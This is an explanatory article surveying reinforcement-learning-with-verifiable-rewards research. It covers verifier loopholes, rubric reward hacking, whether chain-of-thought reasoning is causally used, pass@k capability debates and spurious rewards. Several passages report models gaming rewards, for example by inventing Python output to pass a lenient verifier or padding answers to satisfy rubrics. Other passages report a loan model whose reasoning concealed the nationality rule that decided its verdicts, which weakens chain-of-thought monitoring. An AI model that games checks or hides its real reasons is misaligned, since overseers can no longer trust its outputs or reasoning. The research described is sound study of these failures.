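With "python", training destroyed an ability the models already had. Beyond inserting the word, they learned to write a short program and make up its output, since they couldn't run it. These responses always passed, while responses that actually did the arithmetic passed only when they were right, so the ones with made-up output became dominant.

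Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take the untrained model's responses that contain a given phrase, score them with the accurate verifier and average their advantages. A positive result means the phrase tends to appear in better responses. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. "To the result" was common and had a positive conditional advantage, and the true reward plateaued at 0.68. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a negative conditional advantage, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering, with a true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage but was only about half as common. Correct answers displaced the phrase before the model could exploit it, and the true reward reached 0.89.

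The verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its errors do. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of near misses so that the verifier accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating. A loophole also has no effect if the model never finds it. One model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, and it learned almost as well as it would have with a perfect verifier.

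Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The Olmo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models still needed the right answer to earn the reward.

Using an accurate verifier every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

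Wrong answer keys can also do harm, particularly when they match mistakes the model already tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a model with its own wrong answers as the key. The model earned 149% more reward on average than with correct keys, because it was rewarded for repeating its usual mistakes, but its accuracy suffered.

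Naturally occurring reward errors may be less harmful than planted ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two sets of unit tests for the same 250 programming problems. The original set has about three tests per problem and lets some wrong programs through, while the extended set has about a hundred. Zhang trained a small Qwen coding model five times with each set, for 400 steps each time. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and close to half of the false positives were real bugs. Yet on new problems, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, well within the margin of error. The share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes.

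A likely reason is that these errors have little in common. A bug that passes three tests on one problem earns no reward on the next, whereas "python" worked on all of them. Zhang's models were small and the runs short, so a stronger model might still find a pattern that they did not.

### When a better judge is not enough

Developers often use a language model to grade answers to open-ended questions. These judges can reward confident or familiar phrasing as well as content, and they sometimes give credit for a claim that a response only hints at. Larger judges aren't reliably less prone to these errors, and different judges tend to make the same ones, so adding more judges helps less than one might hope.

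In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's grading mistakes from gaps in the criteria it was given. They trained a Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the judge decided which criteria each response met. Three stronger models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

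A weak judge often gave credit wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria it had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. Early in training on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these credits, and by the end they rejected 65%. The weak judge commonly accepted responses that met only one half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

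Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. When powerful models compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Much of the gain came from criteria that an answer meets by including a particular piece of content. A model can meet more of these by writing more, so even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still have rewarded the longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis supported by correlations, and the comparison without the rubric also relies on language models, which have their own biases.

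Answer-only checks in mathematics can be incomplete in the same way. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), a model starts a problem correctly, makes serious mistakes while listing the possible cases and still reaches the right answer. Such responses were more common on problems the model rarely solved. On many of those problems, its reasoning stayed poor throughout training, even in responses with correct answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether such a response counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim is only a correct final answer, accepting the response is correct and J can be as high as 1. Accepting it is an error if the aim is valid reasoning, but published error rates based on final answers don't count that error.

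## Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

In a multiple-choice experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a small model correctly worked out that the answer was D and then chose A. That mismatch was easy to spot. When the reasoning and the answer agree, a reader can't tell whether the reasoning produced the answer, and an outcome reward is the same either way. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) traces post-hoc rationalization, in which a model settles on an answer first and then writes reasoning that leads to it, to this gap.

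*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of how outcome rewards affect whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. The Stanford team defined two measures of a chain of thought and tracked both during training.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Causal importance compares the model's answer after part of its reasoning with its answer after all of it. Take a chain of T tokens that ends in some answer, right or wrong. Yu and colleagues cut the chain after its first k tokens, make the model answer immediately and record p_k, the probability it gives to that same answer. After the full chain, the probability is p_T. The score averages the difference over every cut:

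causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2, where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the two probabilities are equal, to 1, when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose the model is asked whether 9 is larger than 4, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 after every token of its reasoning. Every p_k equals p_T, so every term and the score are zero, regardless of how careful the reasoning is. Now suppose the model has to multiply 347 by 28, and we cut the chain at only four points to keep the sum short. The model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.1 at the first three points and 0.9 at the end. The first three terms are 0.53 each and the last is 0, so the score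 is about 0.40.

Reasoning can get a low score even when the model needed part of it to reach the answer. If the model settles on an answer by the tenth token of a 100-token chain and uses the other 90 to check it, the score can't exceed 0.1. Chains often continue long after the answer is settled. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on hard benchmarks, between about 32% and 67% of reasoning tokens come after the answer has last changed.

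Sufficiency measures whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, then give the rest to a verifier model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For example, one trained model's reasoning about a small sudoku contained the rules and a plan to deduce the missing numbers, but it never placed one, so nobody could recover the solution from it.

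### What happened during training

Yu and colleagues studied instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The tasks include geometry, rotating matrices and sorting words, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve most of them some of the time before training. Training used GRPO with an outcome reward, 20,000 examples per task and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

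For that Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Outcome rewards therefore can't be relied on to raise either measure. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved much. The smallest Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks, while the largest usually gained in sufficiency.

To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer the same tasks directly. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with both scores below 0.15, the direct-answer models were slightly more accurate, by 5.3 percentage points on average, so learning to write reasoning had brought no gain. On tasks where at least one score was high, the reasoning models were ahead by 18 points. This comparison matters because it doesn't depend on where in the chain the model settled on its answer.

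Causal importance and sufficiency both reliably rose on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, but sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. The threshold isn't sharp, since the same training on the hardest MATH problems raised accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A plausible interpretation is that written steps become important when a model needs them to make a large improvement.

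Studies of other models disagree about the overall effect of reinforcement learning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing a single step from its reasoning changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, and attributes this to reinforcement learning. But that attribution is based on comparing models from different companies, which also differ in many other ways. *RFEval* (2026) compared differently trained versions of the same models and found that reinforcement learning can make written reasoning less faithful to how the model reached its answer.

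### Two remedies

One possibility is that the models rarely wrote useful reasoning to begin with, so the reward had little to reinforce. To test this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out solutions as if teaching a student, and trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Then they ran the usual reinforcement learning. The approximate scores at the end were:

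| Example solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without the worked examples, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With the larger sets of examples, it reached roughly 50–63%. A few dozen examples therefore changed both how the model reasoned and how much it could improve.

The other remedy needs no expert solutions. Yu and colleagues added either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the outcome reward. Rewarding one score generally raised the other too, and accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. They worried that a model might earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains persisted when they removed paraphrases of the question before scoring.

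Causal importance is easier to inflate. A chain that gives the answer only in its last few words will score well even if everything before them is nonsense, because cutting the chain off any earlier removes the answer. One chain from a model rewarded for causal importance looks rather like this. Asked for the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate, the model lists some forty apparently arbitrary numbers and then gives 557 as its answer.

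In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested whether these rewards help on new tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They also tried a reward of their own, based on how much less likely the original answer becomes when the steps of a reasoning chain are shuffled.

| Training reward | Accuracy on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
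| No training | 37.0% |
| Outcome only | 41.8% |
| Outcome and causal importance | 34.2% |
| Outcome and sufficiency | 43.8% |
| Outcome and shuffled steps | 46.8% |

With 500 test problems, gaps of two or three points could be chance, but the drop with causal importance is larger. Yu, Chen and colleagues found that rewards based on cutting or corrupting the chain can lead to less informative reasoning and less self-correction. That makes sense, because a model that explores several routes or checks its work will often reveal the answer early. Making a model depend on its text therefore doesn't necessarily make it reason better.

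### Vestigial reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that reasoning a model writes but doesn't use is a by-product of training. Training reinforces every token of a rewarded response, so text that happens to accompany right answers early on can become a habit. The model may later learn to produce the answer in a single pass through its network. The text then serves no purpose, but nothing removes it unless the reward penalises length. On this account, explaining a chain of thought requires asking why similar text accompanied high reward during training, which may have little to do with how it helps the model now.

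In *Do models say what they learn*, Arditi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model followed this rule in 99.5% of new cases, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. The model treated the shortfall as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American.

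Arditi then made the trained model skip its reasoning. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. This conclusion seems too strong, because a model that guessed would follow the rule half the time, and the trained model lost between 37% and 52% of its margin over guessing.

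Another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the model did use its text. They kept reasoning that never mentioned nationality and changed only the nationality in the application. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. It seems that nationality affected how the model described the applicant's finances, and the model then based its recommendation on that description. One commenter argued that the model had already decided and was using the text as a convenient record, a habit that longer training might remove. Either way, the reasoning affected the answer but left out the real reason for it. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that reasoning tokens can be important in producing an answer without faithfully explaining it.

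The Stanford study has better examples of vestigial text. One model's entire chain of thought on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up as "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

### When a model doesn't need to write

A model that doesn't use the reasoning it writes may still understand the problem. Someone who knows multiplication well can answer 6 × 7 at once, and any steps they write down will come after they have the answer. Similarly, a model may solve an easy problem internally, using a method that would work on new problems, and write out steps only because it was trained to.

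There is good evidence that whether a model uses its written reasoning depends on how difficult the problem is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in one step of a correct chain, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K problems, which Gemma 2 9B usually solves, changing numbers or operations in the step led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of continuations. The same kind of change led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Ignoring the error on the easy problems is hardly a failure of understanding, since the model still got the right answer. Jia and Mu accept that it may have a robust internal method.

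In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer near the start of the reasoning, well before another language model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at the start and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate as the model reading the text, but for GPT-OSS there was still a gap between the two.

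The objection is weaker for the eight tasks in the first remedy. Without the example solutions, the model's accuracy stalled at about 30%, so it hadn't mastered those tasks internally. It had stopped using written reasoning on problems where better reasoning would have helped. The result shows that the model's internal method was inadequate, but not that it was a shortcut, because the examples also taught the model something about how to solve the problems. When a model does answer easy problems accurately, distinguishing a general method from a shortcut requires a test on changed problems, because neither causal importance nor sufficiency can separate the two.

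### Relying on written reasoning

For someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right, it doesn't matter whether the model used its reasoning, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model came to write it. Sufficiency is more relevant here, but it checks only whether a verifier reaches the same answer, not whether the steps are logically correct. In an example from MATH that Yu and colleagues give, the trained model has to find the area above the line y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a square of area 4.5. The model describes a triangle with the wrong corners, calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 and gets 4.5. A verifier could follow this to the right answer without noticing that the shape is wrong.

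Causal importance matters more to someone who reads the reasoning to learn why a model did something, as developers do when they monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. If the answer was fixed before the model wrote anything, innocent-looking reasoning is no evidence of an innocent motive, and a mistake in the reasoning needn't affect the answer. A high score makes the reasoning worth reading, but the reasoning can still leave out the real basis for the answer. The loan model's recommendations depended heavily on its reasoning, which plausibly discussed income and expenses but never mentioned the rule that decided the case.

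## Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning usually raises the share of problems that a model solves on a single try. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may just succeed more often on problems it already solved occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current training only makes models more reliable. They found that trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get enough tries.

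### Comparing models over many tries

Single-try accuracy can't show whether training adds abilities, because it barely distinguishes a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries from one that can't solve it at all. Yue and colleagues therefore compared models by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries, with k as high as 1,024. They reasoned that if training adds abilities, the trained model should still outperform the base model when both get many tries.

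They compared Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems. They also tested models trained for programming and for mathematics with images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models scored higher once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover in a newer Qwen model, whose single-try accuracy rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

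An invented example with two problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. The base model solves problem A in 20% of its responses and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Tries per problem | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% | 50% |
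| 64 | 100% | 73% | 86% | 50% |

GRPO could easily produce this result. With eight responses per group, about 85% of the groups for problem B contain no correct response, so the model learns nothing from them. Every update on A also changes weights that the model uses for B, and may lead it to use the approach that works on A instead of the unusual one that B needs.

### Were the solutions already there?

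Yue and colleagues listed which of the 30 AIME 2024 problems a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve before and after training. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others.

They then measured how readily the base model would have written the trained model's solutions, using a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

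A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. The base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same perplexity as its own most typical responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The test used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token that the base model would choose once in 1,000 tries raises the perplexity by just 0.7%. A solution can therefore have ordinary perplexity even if the base model would almost never produce it.

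Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still scored well above its base model as k grew. Distillation can show a model solutions it would never have produced, whereas reinforcement learning trains it only on its own outputs.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same dataset, one by imitating solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning copy scored higher with a single try (40.8% against 36.0%), but the imitation copy scored higher with 256 tries (66.9% against 55.2%). Reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems the model could solve on four of six benchmarks, while imitation reduced it on none.

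Imitation therefore seems better at giving a small model abilities it lacks. Reinforcement learning may still be able to create abilities, since DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in the first comparison, was itself trained with it.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that training favours sound reasoning, replied that pass@k is the wrong measure because it credits right answers however the model reached them. This matters more as k grows, since a single random guess at an AIME problem is almost never right, but 1,024 guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. In one response that Wen and colleagues reproduce, the base model is asked for a distance inside a tetrahedron. It writes down a wrong formula, never evaluates it and still gives the right answer, 104.

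The metric CoT-Pass@K counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but c, the number of correct responses, includes only those that meet both conditions. If a model gives eight right answers to a problem in 1,024 tries, all through flawed reasoning, its pass@1,024 on that problem is 1 and its CoT-Pass@1,024 is 0.

Checking so many chains by hand was impractical, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge each chain three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model scored higher at every k up to 1,024 on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which came out too late to be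 in the base model's training data.

The new measure made less difference on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model could already solve most problems with sound reasoning within a few tries. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's training, which used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, was a poor match for Minerva's physics problems.

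The AIME result also depends on the judge. In the difficult cases that Wen and colleagues checked by hand, the judge never gave the wrong verdict all three times, but three verdicts from one model can share the same bias. If the judge sometimes accepts flawed chains, the true gap is wider than measured, because this error mostly helps the base model, which writes more flawed chains and needs only one to be accepted. If the judge rejects brief but sound solutions as incomplete, it probably hurts the base model more, since training tends to lengthen responses. The published hand checks are mostly of base-model responses that really were flawed, so they are little evidence of how often the judge rejects sound ones.

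Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses. For the hardest problems each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%, they read every response with a right answer. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had a sound solution for five of six hard problems, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, and the models are smaller than those Wen and colleagues used, but the results give no sign that the base model depended more on luck than the trained model.

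Programming is a better test because a guess will almost never pass a full set of unit tests, though some buggy programs do. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming. Of about 50 problems they list from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed. Flawed reasoning can't explain this result, though it probably explains part of the base models' lead on the AIME.

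Other programming results suggest that training adds abilities. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning beat its starting model by about 10% at every number of tries up to 1,024 on a later set of LiveCodeBench problems. But when Wu and colleagues compared the models across many benchmarks, with at least 1,024 tries per question, the trained model solved 28 questions that the starting model didn't and failed 56 that the starting model had solved. Whether training adds abilities evidently depends on the problems as well as the training.

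### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the losses. Suppose a model gets one response in eight right on a problem. If that is its true success rate, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about a quadrillionth of 1. Even with a true success rate of 1%, pass@256 is 92%. More training on this problem can improve single-try accuracy but can barely raise pass@256. It still makes the model's most common approaches more likely and rarer ones less likely, and other problems may need those rarer approaches.

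Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems for 20 passes. The share of training problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average single-try accuracy on the Minerva and OlympiadBench benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

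Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide real gains. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight responses were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256.

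The model would have learned nothing from these problems under standard GRPO, so Chen and colleagues gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, which made those responses less likely. Since these groups contained no correct solutions to learn from, the model may have improved by trying a wider range of approaches rather than by learning a new one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that sampling more randomly from a trained model improved its results at large k, which supports the idea that variety matters. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, the base model still did better, so lost variety only partly explains its advantage.

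Stopping after five passes, or skipping problems that the model mostly solves, recovered much of the loss. Chen and colleagues also developed a method that weights each problem by how much it can still add to pass@k. With 256 tries, their model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for a model trained with GRPO. This gain came with a small loss in single-try accuracy. All of these results come from 7-billion-parameter models and one training set.

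### Longer and broader training

If the losses come from particular training choices, other choices might avoid them. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve, then widens it once the model starts to explore. The best-known test is ProRL, a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA that trains a small model for thousands of steps on many kinds of task. Its developers reported that the model could solve more problems after training. Wu and colleagues found that the second version had gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics, but lost 175. Some questions would move in each direction by chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

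Generating more responses per problem may help. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the number of responses from 16 to 512. Its average mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0, while further training with 16 responses raised it only to 62.0. This suggests that too few samples caused part of the plateau, but these are single-try scores, so they don't show what happens at large k. In the GSM8K experiment in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026), the base model reached 91.4% at k = 128, a model trained with GRPO reached 88.4%, and one trained with a method that explores more reached 92.9%.

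Model size and the kind of task also matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* describes training on six subjects at once. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at k = 64, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. On Zebra Puzzle, a set of logic puzzles that probably appear less often in pre-training text, both trained models stayed ahead of their base models at large k.

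Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested the role of pre-training by training small models from scratch on word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then using GRPO on problems of various lengths. A program checked every step as well as the answer, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems within the pre-training range, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the GRPO problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range. This would explain much of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues mostly tested subjects that pre-training covers heavily. The models had only 100 million parameters and the problems were artificial, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger models.

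*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives the strongest evidence of a new ability. It describes families of programming tasks that the starting model never solved. Training began with a warm-up stage that rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, then rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Reinforcement learning can therefore add abilities, but in this case it first had to reward partial success.

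### What the dispute decides

In the strictest sense, the base model can already produce every solution, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they limit k, the number of tries, to what is practical for a researcher. Whether training adds an ability therefore depends partly on how many tries one allows. In one test by Wu and colleagues, training raised single-try accuracy on hard graph-colouring puzzles from 12% to 96%, yet the base model and the trained model both solved every puzzle within 2,048 tries.

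If a model shows a skill only once in 1,000 tries, training that makes the skill dependable may add a new ability in practice. Without an answer key, a user has no easy way to find the one good response, and a majority vote will usually discard it. Reliability also compounds across steps. A task with three steps that each succeed 10% of the time succeeds once in 1,000 tries, but at 90% per step it succeeds 73% of the time. More reliable steps can therefore let a model complete longer tasks for the first time, provided it can combine them.

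Transfer is a separate matter, because a model can become more reliable on its training problems without improving on others. Yue and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its training problems and on new ones from the same collection of olympiad-level mathematics:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
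| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model improved almost as much on new problems as on the training problems, with little loss in pass@256. Some of this early gain may come from learning to put answers in the expected format, which base models often don't do. Over the next 300 steps, it gained 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. Most of what it learned in that period was specific to the training problems, even though the new ones came from the same source.

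## Why do some models improve when the reward is random or wrong?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that rewarding responses at random improved one model's mathematics score almost as much as rewarding correct responses did. This is surprising because right and wrong responses earn a random reward equally often, so it should teach the model nothing.

Shao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems for 300 steps, changing only the reward. The model had seen a large amount of extra mathematics in pre-training, and it scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before the experiment.

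| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model commonly gives | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from the random and wrong rewards, or got worse. The gains from these rewards were also smaller on new problems. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the models' training data was collected, correct rewards clearly did best, and the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

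A model can therefore improve on a benchmark without learning anything from the reward. If a new reward raises a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 20 points, a random reward might have done as well. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods, one that rewards majority answers and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that single-problem training helps only in subjects where the model is already strong. For Qwen2.5-7B, it worked about as well as training on a full dataset in mathematics but helped little with difficult logic puzzles.

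### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing a Python program and predicting its output, since it can't run the program. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses to MATH-500. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training with most rewards, the share of responses containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

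If each style had kept its original accuracy, this shift would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59%, nearly half of the gain from random rewards. A test without training gives a larger estimate. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a habit that random rewards might strengthen helps only a model that is good at it.

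Code can't be the whole explanation. Rewarding boxed answers stopped helping when responses with Python were excluded from the reward, but rewarding wrong answers raised MATH-500 scores just as much with this exclusion as without it. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also encouraged other useful habits, such as repeating less text. Wrong answers can also be informative, because many are close to the right one and come from largely sound work.

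### How clipping could strengthen a habit

A random reward favours no habit on average, so something else must cause the improvement. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one batch of responses can change the model. The algorithm usually makes several updates from each batch. With the standard setting of 0.2, it stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its value before those updates, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

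Between these limits, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Above the upper limit, clipping blocks the upward pushes, so the remaining downward ones pull the probability back. Below the lower limit, only upward pushes remain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example of how this treats likely tokens differently:

| Original probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Effect of clipping |
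|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Pulls the token back from both sides |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | Pulls the token back only when it falls |

The more likely token's upper limit is above 1, so its probability can never reach it. Clipping can therefore stop that token from becoming much less likely, but not from becoming more likely. Over many updates, this could make the model's most common choices even more common, whether or not they are right.

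Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. None of the runs reproduced the steady gain over 650 steps, although some improved or got worse by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the published version presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same model and random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. The calculation is less convincing than the runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under a random reward, the unclipped updates mostly cancel out, so clipping's much smaller contribution could still matter if it always points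 the same way.

### Memorised test problems

Clipping might explain why training on random rewards changes the model, but not why the change leads to right answers. Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks how many make 2^24 a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

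On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, neither model completed any question exactly. This is strong evidence of contamination in MATH-500, but it doesn't show that memory caused the gains, because a contaminated model can also be good at mathematics.

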